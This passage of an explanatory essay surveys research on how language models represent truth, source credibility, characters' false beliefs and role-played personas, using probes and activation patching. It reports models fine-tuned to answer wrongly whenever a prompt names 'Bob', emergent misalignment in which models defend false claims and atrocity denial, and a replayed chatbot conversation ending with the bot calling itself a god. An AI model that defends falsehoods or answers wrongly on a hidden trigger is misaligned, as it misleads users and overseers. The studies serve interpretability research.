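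The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also limited. In 2,913 news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that annotators had labelled 2.1% of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were randomly distributed. But such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not happen would count as containing a false event, so the result is weak evidence about whether false claims cluster.

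The more serious problem is that the "true" attribute in this model is just the one that appears most often with a subject. If most pages repeat the myth that people use ten per cent of their brains, the same mechanism would learn it as fact and respond to a correct statement about brains as it does to a false one.

### When errors agree with one another

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours truth when correct solutions are no more common than wrong ones. Krestnikov trained models on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

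The usual way to score such an experiment is to compare the correct solution with one wrong one, which unfairly favours the truth. If an error can take ten forms, a model that matches frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05, so the correct solution is more probable in every comparison. Krestnikov instead summed the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce. A model that matches frequencies then gives the correct solution exactly 50% of the total.

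At 86 million parameters, the correct solution got 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when one false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to the wrong solutions being shorter. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast on a related test. On the main data, smaller models did not favor correct solutions even when the errors were random.

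The model could also favor a consistent false rule because it was more common. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Krestnikov found one exception to the general pattern, a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem. With that rule, the model preferred the correct solution in 55.6% of pairs, for reasons that remain unclear.

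Krestnikov claimed in the first version that models resist a false rule more strongly the more complicated it is, but withdrew the claim because the stricter measure did not support it. Resistance seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error. Misremembered dates vary from writer to writer, so the truth has an advantage. Myths and conspiracy theories are more like the consistent rule, because many people repeat the same version.

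### Learning which sources to trust

Real documents also contain clues about their source, and models can learn from these clues which documents to believe. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each in two styles. After fine-tuning on both, Llama 2 7B gave a higher probability to the newspaper version than to the novel version in 64% of tests, and than to the social media version in 61%. It also gave a higher probability to well-spelled biographies than to badly spelled ones in 60% of tests. The preference for newspapers remained when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel.

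The people in these biographies were invented, so no version of their lives was true. Li and colleagues suggest that models favour text with features that accompanied agreement with other text in the training data. To test this, they fine-tuned the model on data in which one group of invented newspapers usually agreed with other biographies and another group usually didn't. The model then preferred the first group's claims about new people. Similar training removed the model's preference for newspaper style over novel style when both agreed with other text equally often, and reversed it when the novels agreed more often.

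A model can learn to treat even a meaningless label as a sign of reliability. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases and put one of two random strings before each statement identifying an alias. Statements with one string agreed with the questions and answers in the training data, while statements with the other contradicted them. When the model was later trained on statements about new aliases, without questions to check them against, it made more use of those with the reliable string.

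The effect was small, but it could outweigh direct evidence. When the strings correctly marked reliability 95% of the time, the model relied more on false statements with the reliable string than on true statements with the unreliable one. *Taken out of context* (2023) similarly reports that models fine-tuned on conflicting descriptions of chatbots learned to give the more reliable news source's answers.

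The credibility of sources mattered much less in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. The model was fine-tuned on 40,000 generated documents that all supported the same claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with more or less credible ones made no clear difference. Whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly mattered more. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other experiments, because clues about reliability are less useful when every document agrees.

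What the model had already learned also affected how well a false claim took hold, and the probability it gave the claim before training was a good predictor of this. After training on forty thousand consistent documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but it kept enough of its earlier knowledge of physics to identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text.

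Repetition can also overcome a model's preference for credible sources within a prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting documents and found that the models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference.

### Truth, or what careful writers say?

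Another explanation for most of these results is that models learn what careful writers say. Careful writers are usually right, so a model that predicts them well will also do well on most tests of truth. For example, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) found in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* that larger versions of Google's PaLM 2 agreed more often with fact-checkers, scoring up to 80% on a measure that weights each type of verdict equally. Because the test uses the fact-checkers' verdicts as the correct answers, it can't distinguish a model that has learned the truth from one that has learned what fact-checkers say.

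Part of the rival explanation is easy to test by varying style and truth separately. If models respond only to careful style, they should treat a false claim in polished prose as true and a true claim full of spelling mistakes as false.

Surprising facts make it possible to separate truth from plausibility. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models example claims that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", then tested the models on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned only what sounds true would do badly on this test. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between following truth and plausibility, so more training did not steadily improve their answers.

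Even a perfect score on that test would not rule out the rival explanation, because careful writers know about Mercury. Ruling it out requires cases where careful writers are wrong. Before the 1960s, many geologists rejected continental drift, although published work already described matching fossils on separate continents. If a model trained only on text from that period represented drift as true, it would have learned something other than the geologists' opinion. If it did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because someone who cared only about the truth might have read the same evidence and sided with the geologists.

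Training a model on text about an invented world would give a clearer result. Suppose every careful author writes that a lake is 900 metres deep, while badly spelled ships' logs record that the sounding line touched the bottom at 1,200 metres. The model could predict what the careful authors write next without knowing the real depth, but it would need the real depth to predict the next ship's log. If its internal representation of truth favoured 1,200 metres even when it predicted that the careful authors would write 900, the careful-writers explanation would fail for that model.

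## How does a model keep a character's beliefs apart from the facts?

A text can report a belief that its author rejects. After "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red", the next sentence may be about what Anna thinks or about the cup itself, so a model needs to keep track of both colours to predict what follows. The mixture formula doesn't cover this case, because the text has only one author, who is describing someone with a different view.

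Psychologists use false-belief stories to test whether children can keep a character's beliefs apart from the facts. Someone moves an object while a character is away, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. A language model might pass by repeating whichever place the story mentioned last, so researchers have also looked inside models for representations of the character's belief and of the facts.

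### Oat milk and almond milk

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories about people such as Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. After each story came a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on Mistral 7B's attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Some probes predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and others whether Noor would believe it.

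Many heads contained information about what was true in the story. Most heads contained no usable information about Noor's belief, but probes on a small group of heads in the middle layers predicted it with more than 80% accuracy.

Mistral used this information poorly. When it had to choose between two answers about Noor's belief, it was right only 33% of the time if the belief was false. Pushing the activations towards the pattern for "Noor believes this, but it is false" raised its accuracy to 66%, whereas random pushes changed nothing. The push also lowered accuracy from 95% to 85% in stories where Noor's belief was true. Pushing towards Noor's belief alone did not help, possibly because the signal for the true state of the pitcher was too strong.

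A model's representation of a character's belief also seems less stable than its representation of the facts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work on more models, in which the representation of an all-knowing reader's view was fairly stable but the representation of other people's beliefs changed with irrelevant details of the prompt.

### Looking back through the story

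Probes show where a model has information about a belief, but not how it finds the right belief to answer a question. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked this out, mainly in Llama 3 70B, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They ran the model on two stories, copied some of its activations from one run into the other, and checked how the answer changed.

Prakash and colleagues gave a model two stories. In the first, Bob fills a container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes is in her container, the model answers "coffee". In the second, Carla goes first and uses tea. They then copied the model's internal state at the last token of the second prompt into the first. The answer changed to "tea", the second prompt's answer, when they copied the state from late layers. When they used the middle layers instead, the model answered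 "beer", which is wrong for both prompts.

This happens because the middle layers hold a reference to a drink's position in the story and don't yet hold its name. In the second story the reference points to the first drink, which in Bob's story is beer. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. As it reads, the model marks each character, object and drink as first or second, and stores the marks for a character and object alongside the drink that goes with them. When a question names Carla and her container, the model uses their marks to find the position of the right drink, and a few layers later uses that position to retrieve the word.

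Another lookback handles what characters can see. If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model looks back to that sentence when asked about Bob and adds Carla's action to his beliefs. Without such a sentence, the correct answer about Carla's container is that Bob doesn't know. A character in these stories who misses something usually lacks a belief instead of holding a false one, so the stories don't show how a model chooses between a believed colour and a real one.

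### One slot and two routers

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied that choice. Their prompts stated what colour Anna thought the cup was and what colour it really was, in random order, and ended with "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is". A model could label one colour as Anna's belief when storing it, or it could store both colours in the same way and select one only when it reaches the final phrase.

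Steele and colleagues looked for where the model stores the colour by searching for a subspace, a small set of directions among the thousands in its activations. They adjusted the subspace until copying only that part of the activations from a prompt about a red cup into a prompt about a blue one changed the answer from "blue" to "red". They call this subspace the value slot.

They then used a slot found using only questions about belief to swap colours in questions about reality. It worked 87 to 95% as well there, depending on the model, while a random subspace had almost no effect. The result also held when the slot was found using questions about reality and tested on questions about belief, and when the prompts used materials instead of colours. If the slot found using questions about belief had carried a belief label, it should have had much less control over answers about reality.

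The label may still be present in that part of the network. In one Qwen model, a linear probe on the colour token perfectly distinguished believed colours from real ones. The swaps show only that the component controlling the colour in the answer doesn't also determine whose colour it is.

A separate subspace at the end of the question, which Steele and colleagues call a router, determines whether the model answers with the fact or the character's belief. Suppose a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. The model usually completes "The cup is" with "red". Steele and colleagues tested what happens when the router's part of the state is copied from a different prompt, such as one in which Ben believes that a box is green. The answer changed to "blue" every time. It would have changed to "green" if the copied part contained a colour, so the copied part had only switched the question from reality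 to belief. Copying a router from a prompt about reality had the opposite effect, making the model complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "red".

Belief and reality have separate routers, and using one in place of the other produced at most 28% of the normal effect. Removing a router also damaged ordinary answers, which suggests that the model normally uses it. Copying is weaker evidence of this because it can push a network into states it never reaches by itself. In OLMo 2 7B, removing the belief router reduced correct answers about beliefs from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router reduced those about reality from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions made almost no difference.

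In one check, copying a belief router into a question that already asked about belief should have changed nothing, but in the Qwen models it sometimes disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues attribute this to the slightly unusual state that the copied prompt produces. The prompts also followed a few fixed templates, so the mechanism found for simple sentences may not extend to a novel.

The result changes how to interpret the earlier work. Zhu and colleagues could read and shift a character's belief, but their probes didn't separate the content of the belief from the choice of whose view to report. Anyone who intervened only where the colour is stored would find no separation between belief and reality. The router may be part of the lookback system that Prakash and colleagues described, but nobody has tested this yet.

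### Stated and inferred beliefs

A writer can state that Anna believes the cup is blue, or let readers infer it from the fact that Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue but did not see anyone repaint it red. Steele and colleagues found that models represent both kinds of belief in largely the same subspace. In the base models, a subspace trained on one kind controlled the other with 74 to 97% of its usual strength, although in one instruction-tuned Qwen model the figure fell to 47% for transfer in one direction.

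When Steele and colleagues changed which painter the character had seen, the inferred belief switched to the other colour in about 99% of cases. When they added a sentence about visibility after a stated belief, the belief stayed the same in 95 to 100% of cases. A stated belief therefore goes directly into the slot, while an inferred one needs the visibility lookback. Prakash and colleagues had described only the route for inferred beliefs.

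Models can also revise a character's belief when the character gets new evidence. Steele and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini stories in which a character held a belief about an object's colour and someone then painted the object a different colour. If the character saw the painting, the model reported the new colour 91% of the time. If the character didn't see it, the model kept the old colour 84% of the time. This is roughly what a reader would do, though the study tested only one model and didn't examine its internal computation.

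### Which models can do it?

Steele and colleagues tested five model families and found that the ability to infer a belief from what a character saw appeared between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Three models of about 3 billion parameters failed, two of them because they favoured the most recently mentioned colour. Three models of 7 billion succeeded whatever order the colours were mentioned in. But only the Qwen family had a model at both sizes, so the threshold depends on comparing different families.

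Part of the difference also comes from how the question is asked. With four worked examples, a 3-billion-parameter model inferred beliefs correctly 87% of the time. Examples did not help when the prompt gave both a believed and a real colour. On those prompts, the model learned a strategy that depended on sentence order.

Beliefs about beliefs are harder. When told that Ben thinks the cup is blue and Anna knows it is red, then asked what Anna thinks Ben thinks, the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B answered correctly only 9% of the time, usually giving the real colour instead. The instruction-tuned version scored 94%. The base version could also answer correctly when the prompt told it to work out Ben's belief first and then Anna's view of it.

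Other tests give more mixed results. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* found that only 34% of 41 open models were sensitive to what a character could know, and that larger models were more sensitive. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the". This may come from how people usually write, since they have less reason to write "thinks" when the belief is obviously true.

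Long conversations are still difficult for the best models. The blog post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a rerun of FANToM, a 2023 test in which people join and leave a conversation and so miss some of what is said. On the strictest score, which requires a correct answer to every question about what the participants know, GPT-5.5 got 67.4%, compared with 12.3% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 87.5% for people. Some of the remaining errors are debatable. In one conversation, Collin calls Nina "Elena" when he greets her, and Elena had heard a story that Nina missed. The model answered that Collin believes Nina knows the story, which the test marked wrong.

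### When the model's knowledge leaks in

In the cup stories, nothing a model learned in training favours blue or red. But when a character's belief conflicts with something the model has learned, that knowledge can distort the model's report of the belief.

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked ten models and 94 people what probability a speaker had in mind, given sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today." The sentences used 14 different expressions of uncertainty. When nobody could check the statement, such as whether someone's boss has two pets, seven of the models matched the most common human answers better than individual people did.

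They then used statements that were plainly true or false, such as statements about the capital of Peru. The speaker's words were the same in both cases, so the speaker's probability should have been about the same. But the six best models' answers averaged 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones. With 400 more statements from school science questions, the gap was between 6 and 17 points for every model except the smallest. People's answers shifted much less.

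We can describe the leak as a linear pool of the speaker's credence and the model's own:

reported probability = (1 − λ) × speaker's credence + λ × model's credence.

If the model's credence is near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones, a gap of 7 points corresponds to a λ of 0.07. The formula is only a summary, and some of the shift could be reasonable, because a speaker who calls a well-known fact "likely" may be surer of it than the word suggests. The leak is still useful evidence. You can't tell from Sonia's words whether the statement is true, so something else in the model must be affecting the answer.

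Facts can leak much more into a model's account of a speaker's beliefs when the speaker is the user. James Zou gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe people use only 10% of their brains, then asks it what fraction they, the user, believe people use. The model explains that the idea is a myth instead of answering "10%".

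Zou and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the statement began "I believe that", but only 1.6% less likely when it began "Mary believes that". A model that can report Mary's mistake can presumably represent the user's as well, so the larger gap probably reflects an assistant's tendency to correct the user.

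That explanation does not cover every failure. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to design and run experiments on sentences such as "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles", when the final was in New Jersey. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost always right when asked where the final really was. When asked where the person believed it was, they gave the believed place only 49%, 55% and 69% of the time, in multiple-choice tests designed to be difficult. These models therefore confuse the two almost entirely in one direction, with the real facts affecting their answers about the character's belief.

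Small base models sometimes gave the fact when asked for the belief, and sometimes the reverse. In Pythia 1B, Wang and colleagues found one attention head that mattered mainly for reporting James's belief and three others that mattered for giving the fact. Disabling the single head lowered accuracy about beliefs from 86% to 34%. Disabling the other three lowered accuracy about facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy about beliefs to 100%. However, Los Angeles is the only place named in the prompt, so a model can answer the belief question by copying it. The single head may help the model copy, and the other three may stop it from copying, without any of them representing a belief. Steele and colleagues avoided this problem by putting both colours in the prompt.

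### Whose reality is it?

These experiments use "reality" to mean different things. For Wang and colleagues, it is a fact the model learned in training. In the cup and pitcher stories, it is whatever the narrator states. Zhu and colleagues call the all-knowing reader's view the model's own belief, but their probes measured only what was true in the story.

A sentence with three possible answers would separate these meanings: "Anna believes that water boils at 50°C, but in reality it boils at 80°C." If the slot and routers work here as they do for cups, the model should answer 50 for Anna and 80 for reality, neither of which is the 100°C it learned in training. *Belief-reality separation* does not include such a test, but its companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), found that the same arrangement of slot and router also handles things like paintings and hypothetical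 situations. The narrator's reality looks like one more viewpoint the model can select.

This is good evidence that models can represent several viewpoints on the same object and that these representations control what they write. It supports the claim that a simulated person's beliefs can be represented inside a model, not just reflected in its text. But the reality router leads to the narrator's account, which can be as wrong as Anna's. To find out what a model treats as true of the world, researchers have used truth probes trained on ordinary factual statements and checked whether the readings change when the model itself plays the mistaken character.

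## Does playing a character change what the model internally treats as true?

A model playing Charles Darwin may write that light travels through an aether, but deny it when speaking as the Assistant. Playing the character may change what the model represents as true, or only what it writes. Truth probes, which are linear probes trained to separate true statements from false ones, can help distinguish these possibilities.

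### How a truth probe works

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave the model LLaMA-13B simple statements that nobody disputes, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", and recorded its activations at the full stop. Their simplest probe subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false).

The result is a direction in activation space. To score a new statement, the probe multiplies each of the statement's activations by the matching entry of θ and adds up the products. A high score means the activations lie towards the true side. Another function can turn the score into a number between 0 and 1, but that number is the probe's confidence in a label, and the method does not make it the model's credence.

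Probes trained only on number comparisons could tell true from false statements about the meanings of Spanish words with at least 92% accuracy, so they must detect something more general than the sizes of numbers. But probes trained on statements about cities did poorly on the same statements with "not" added, though training on both versions helped.

A probe might detect only whether the model assigns a high probability to a text, rather than whether the text is true. To check this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely wording in text that made no factual claims. These probes were generally bad at separating true statements from false ones. Likelihood and truth do differ in the model, which gives the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" a higher probability than the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four".

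Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction. They asked it to label statements as true or false and subtracted θ from its activations on the true ones. This changed its average answer from "TRUE" with 77% probability to "FALSE" with 92% probability. But a direction computed in the same way from likely and unlikely text had 43 to 80% as much effect, depending on the model and the test. Likelihood may therefore explain part of the effect of adding or subtracting the direction, even though it poorly explains how the probe classifies statements.

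### A probe that found Alice's opinion

Truth probes of this kind need statements that people have already labelled. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It completes each question with both "Yes" and "No", then looks for a direction that gives the two completions probabilities that add up to 1, as credences in a claim and its negation should. For each question, it tries to minimise

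(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

The second term discourages the method from giving both answers a probability of 0.5.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that truth is only one of many things that satisfy this condition. Suppose p(yes) is 1 and p(no) is 0 for every question that contains the word "banana", and the reverse for every other question. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the penalty is zero. The same is true of any other property that a question either has or lacks. A character's opinions can satisfy the condition just as well as the facts.

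This also happened in practice. Farquhar and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews, each with a randomly chosen statement that Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did not predict whether the review was positive.

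In another test, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it did not state her answer to the final question. Almost half of the probes found by contrast-consistent search predicted the wrong answer Alice would give about a company. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that even these probes may not have found a representation of Alice's belief. In the film test, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one in Alice's opinion. That explanation fits the company test less well, because the prompt contained no answer from Alice to match. Probes trained on labelled examples worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the correct answers. The unsupervised methods failed because they picked up the most prominent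 feature.

### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

If a model learns to give wrong answers in one setting, a probe trained in another might still find the right ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight models separately on each of 12 tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it named Bob. In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

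Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to track either. On Bob's prompts, the probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between the truthful and untruthful settings, and still recovered 75% when the researchers trained it on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. In layers closer to the output, probes sometimes tracked Bob's answers instead.

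The result matches what Joshi and colleagues found in small arithmetic networks, but the fine-tuning rewarded the models for keeping the right answer available, because they needed it whenever Alice appeared. Bob is also only a name attached to a rule for making mistakes, whereas someone like Darwin has a body of beliefs, many of which the model has to infer.

### Fifteen characters from the past

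Sturgeon and colleagues tested ten historical figures, including Darwin and Ada Lovelace, and five general types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character they collected 120 false claims that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false claims on matching topics that the character would have rejected. A probe that responds only to present-day truth should treat both sets alike, so any difference in its response shows the character's influence.

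The researchers changed the models in five ways.

| Method | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Prompting | A description of the character's identity, era, style and knowledge |
| Examples in the prompt | Up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the name |
| Persona fine-tuning | 300 answers written in character |
| Character training | Training towards answers that fit a written account of the character, then on self-descriptions in character |
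| Emergent misalignment | Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, with no historical character |

The researchers mainly tested Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the central tests on Qwen 3 8B. Llama identified itself as the character 100% of the time after prompting and 98% after persona fine-tuning, but only 50% after 32 examples. So if the probe's readings barely changed after prompting or fine-tuning, a failure to adopt the role was not the reason.

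To compare models that had gone through different training, Sturgeon and colleagues put the scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (raw score − false average) / (true average − false average).

Ordinary false statements average 0 on this scale and true ones average 1. The "lift" is how far training moves a set of claims towards 1.

They also tested behaviour. They wrote a false claim into the conversation as the model's own reply and followed it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama.

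| Method | Lift | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The lifts on Qwen were smaller but came in the same order, at 0.04, 0.089 and 0.15.

Persona fine-tuning therefore produced a convincing Darwin without moving Darwin's mistaken beliefs far towards the true side. The model also gave up most of them when challenged, often while still speaking as Darwin. Good acting wouldn't fully explain this. The researchers' description of Darwin does call him modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty, but modesty alone wouldn't make a character so much readier to abandon false claims than true ones. The fine-tuned models defended 65% of the claims that were both true and accepted in the character's time.

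### How far can we trust the ranking?

The three rows of results measure slightly different things. For emergent misalignment, the lift of 0.28 comes from claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. The 56% covers 13 categories of false claims, some as harmless as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The misaligned models also defended harmless falsehoods at high rates, although the probe's scores for those falsehoods rose by only 0.01 on Llama. A model may therefore defend a claim without representing it as true. A general tendency to defend its own statements can't fully explain this, because the misaligned Llama defended only 35% of the true statements it had made.

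The figure of 0.124 for character training is also ambiguous. Sturgeon and colleagues call it a lift in one place, but elsewhere they describe it as the difference between the lift for claims the character would have believed and the lift for the matched claims. They measured it at layer 30. At layer 56, the same difference was 0.201 after character training and −0.029 after persona fine-tuning, so the two methods differ more there than in the table.

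The measured effect of character training depends on the probe. Probes retrained on each changed model give 0.201. The original model's probe gives about 0.04, and keeping that probe's direction but recomputing the averages for true and false statements gives 0.39. All three are positive, which is decent evidence that character training moved the character's beliefs towards the true side, but the size of the movement is very uncertain.

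Character training also changed how the models treated modern facts that the character's era would have rejected. The retrained probes gave these facts lower scores relative to truths the era accepted, and the models denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original Llama did. The original model's probe did not show this drop, but the denials suggest that the change wasn't just an artefact of retraining the probe.

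Emergent misalignment had a larger effect even when the amount of training was the same. With 7,049 examples each and the same training settings, a Llama model trained on bad medical advice had a lift of 0.44, compared with 0.17 for one trained to be Ada Lovelace. The misaligned model defended 46% of its false claims, and the Lovelace model defended 3%.

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already has, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world. Their evidence is that misalignment turned the model's truth direction much further than persona fine-tuning did. But they measured the two turns at different layers. At layer 56, character training turned the direction further than emergent misalignment did, though it affected the scores less, so a large turn is weak evidence that the model's view of the world has changed.

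### A large gap with a small lift

Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Sturgeon and colleagues report its effect mainly with another measure, the "protection gap". This gap is the change in the raw score of claims the character would have believed, minus the change for matched claims the character would have rejected. At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was 0.86 after prompting, 0.93 after persona fine-tuning, 0.46 after 32 examples and 0.56 after character training.

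A raw gap of 0.86 is not necessarily larger than a lift of 0.05, because the two numbers are on different scales. The size of a raw unit depends on the probe. If the averages for true and false statements were 10 raw units apart, a raw gap of 0.86 would be 0.086 on the calibrated scale, and if they were 20 apart, it would be 0.043.

A gap can also open without any claim moving towards the true side. At layer 30, prompting changed the raw scores as follows.

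| Claims | Change in raw score |
|---|---|
| False, but the character would have believed them | −0.91 |
| False, and the character would have rejected them | −1.88 |
| True, and accepted in the character's time | −1.61 |

The gap here is −0.91 − (−1.88) = 0.97, although the prompt lowered the probe's scores for all three sets, even the true statements. "Protection" here means that scores for the character's mistaken beliefs fell the least. For Qwen, Sturgeon and colleagues report the gap on the calibrated scale. Prompting produced a gap of only about 0.03, and only nine of the 15 characters had a positive gap.

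Some of the gap on Llama has little to do with the particular character. With 32 facts from the right person's life in the prompt, the gap at layer 30 was 0.88. With facts from the other characters' lives it was 0.67, about three quarters as large, and with ordinary encyclopedia facts it was 0.33. On Qwen, only the right biography produced a positive gap.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on plain text and applied them to text in a chat format. In that format, a probe at layer 56 of Llama scored a random true statement higher than a random false one 92% of the time, but around layer 30 the probes did no better than chance. The layer-30 results, including the comparison of biographies, are therefore less reliable than those from layer 56.

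### When a conversation reverses the reading

Some conversations have a much stronger effect on truth probes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's "Yes" and "No" answers to questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" When they told the model that it was "opposite day", the probe's scores flipped, so false answers scored as factual. The probe had apparently learned which answer the model was supposed to give. They then added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to rely on something that stayed the same with or without the opposite-day instruction.

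In longer conversations, even the improved probe's scores reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation, while its scores for general science questions stayed much the same. In one conversation, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers took both conversations from other sources and replayed them as if Gemma had written the chatbot's part. Gemma's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero, compared with a drop from 99% to 95% on general questions.

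Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversal to role-play, not a change of belief. When they had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the scores flipped depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. Questions like "Do you experience qualia?" are a poor test of whether the model has changed what it treats as true, because the answer may depend on who is speaking, and the chakra questions are a better test.

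These results seem to conflict with the stable readings that Sturgeon and colleagues found, but Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own answer, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues scored a statement in the user's message. A model could represent "Yes" as the right answer for its role and still represent the same claim as false when a user makes it. This difference probably doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's turn.

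The content of the conversation may matter more. In the chakra conversation, the chatbot had argued for the claims that the questions were about, while a description of Darwin need not mention the aether. To separate these explanations, researchers could have the model defend the aether as Darwin for several turns and then score the claim in both positions.

### From a probe's reading to a belief

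Later work found that truth probes depend heavily on their setting. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the truth direction varies with the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put other sentences before a claim and measured how the claim's probe score changed. Relevant evidence changed the score, as it should change a credence, but unrelated sentences often did too.

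*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes trained on facts about the real world also worked on facts within fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". So a high probe score doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents a claim as true of the real world. The same probes did little better than chance when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user, or when the prompt told it to pretend to be a dishonest person. A probe trained on all these cases worked well on each of them. So when a probe trained only on real-world facts fails because the model is playing a role, the model may still contain the information that the probe misses.

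A probe might measure several things other than belief, including how plausible a claim sounds. Expert physicists once believed in the aether, so a probe that measured plausibility should score it above claims that people of the time would have rejected. But on the original Llama, the claims the characters would have believed averaged a raw score of −1.10, slightly below the −0.97 for the matched claims.

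A probe might also measure what the character would endorse. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a separate probe to distinguish the claims a character would have believed from the matched ones, and it was right 95% of the time. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, so the two probes measured different things. When they removed the endorsement direction from the activations of the character-trained models, 61% of the effect remained on Llama and 78% on Qwen.

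None of these controls separates truth from what educated people believe today. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements can't, because all of them are uncontroversial, and Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on the same kind of statements. The characters' mistakes can't separate the two either, because modern experts reject all of them.

But even a probe that measured only expert opinion would show that a model playing Darwin still represents what a modern physicist would say about the aether, although no modern physicist is speaking. This counts against the view that a model represents only the beliefs of whoever is writing. Someone who thinks that only simulated people have beliefs can still treat the physicist as another simulated person.

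## What could count as the model's own credence?

Given the page about brains, a base model assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.575, because the page is 30% likely to come from a careful writer and 70% likely to come from a repeater. That number is one candidate for the model's credence in the claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains. There are at least five other candidates, and the model may have no credence in the claim at all.

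### The probability of agreeing

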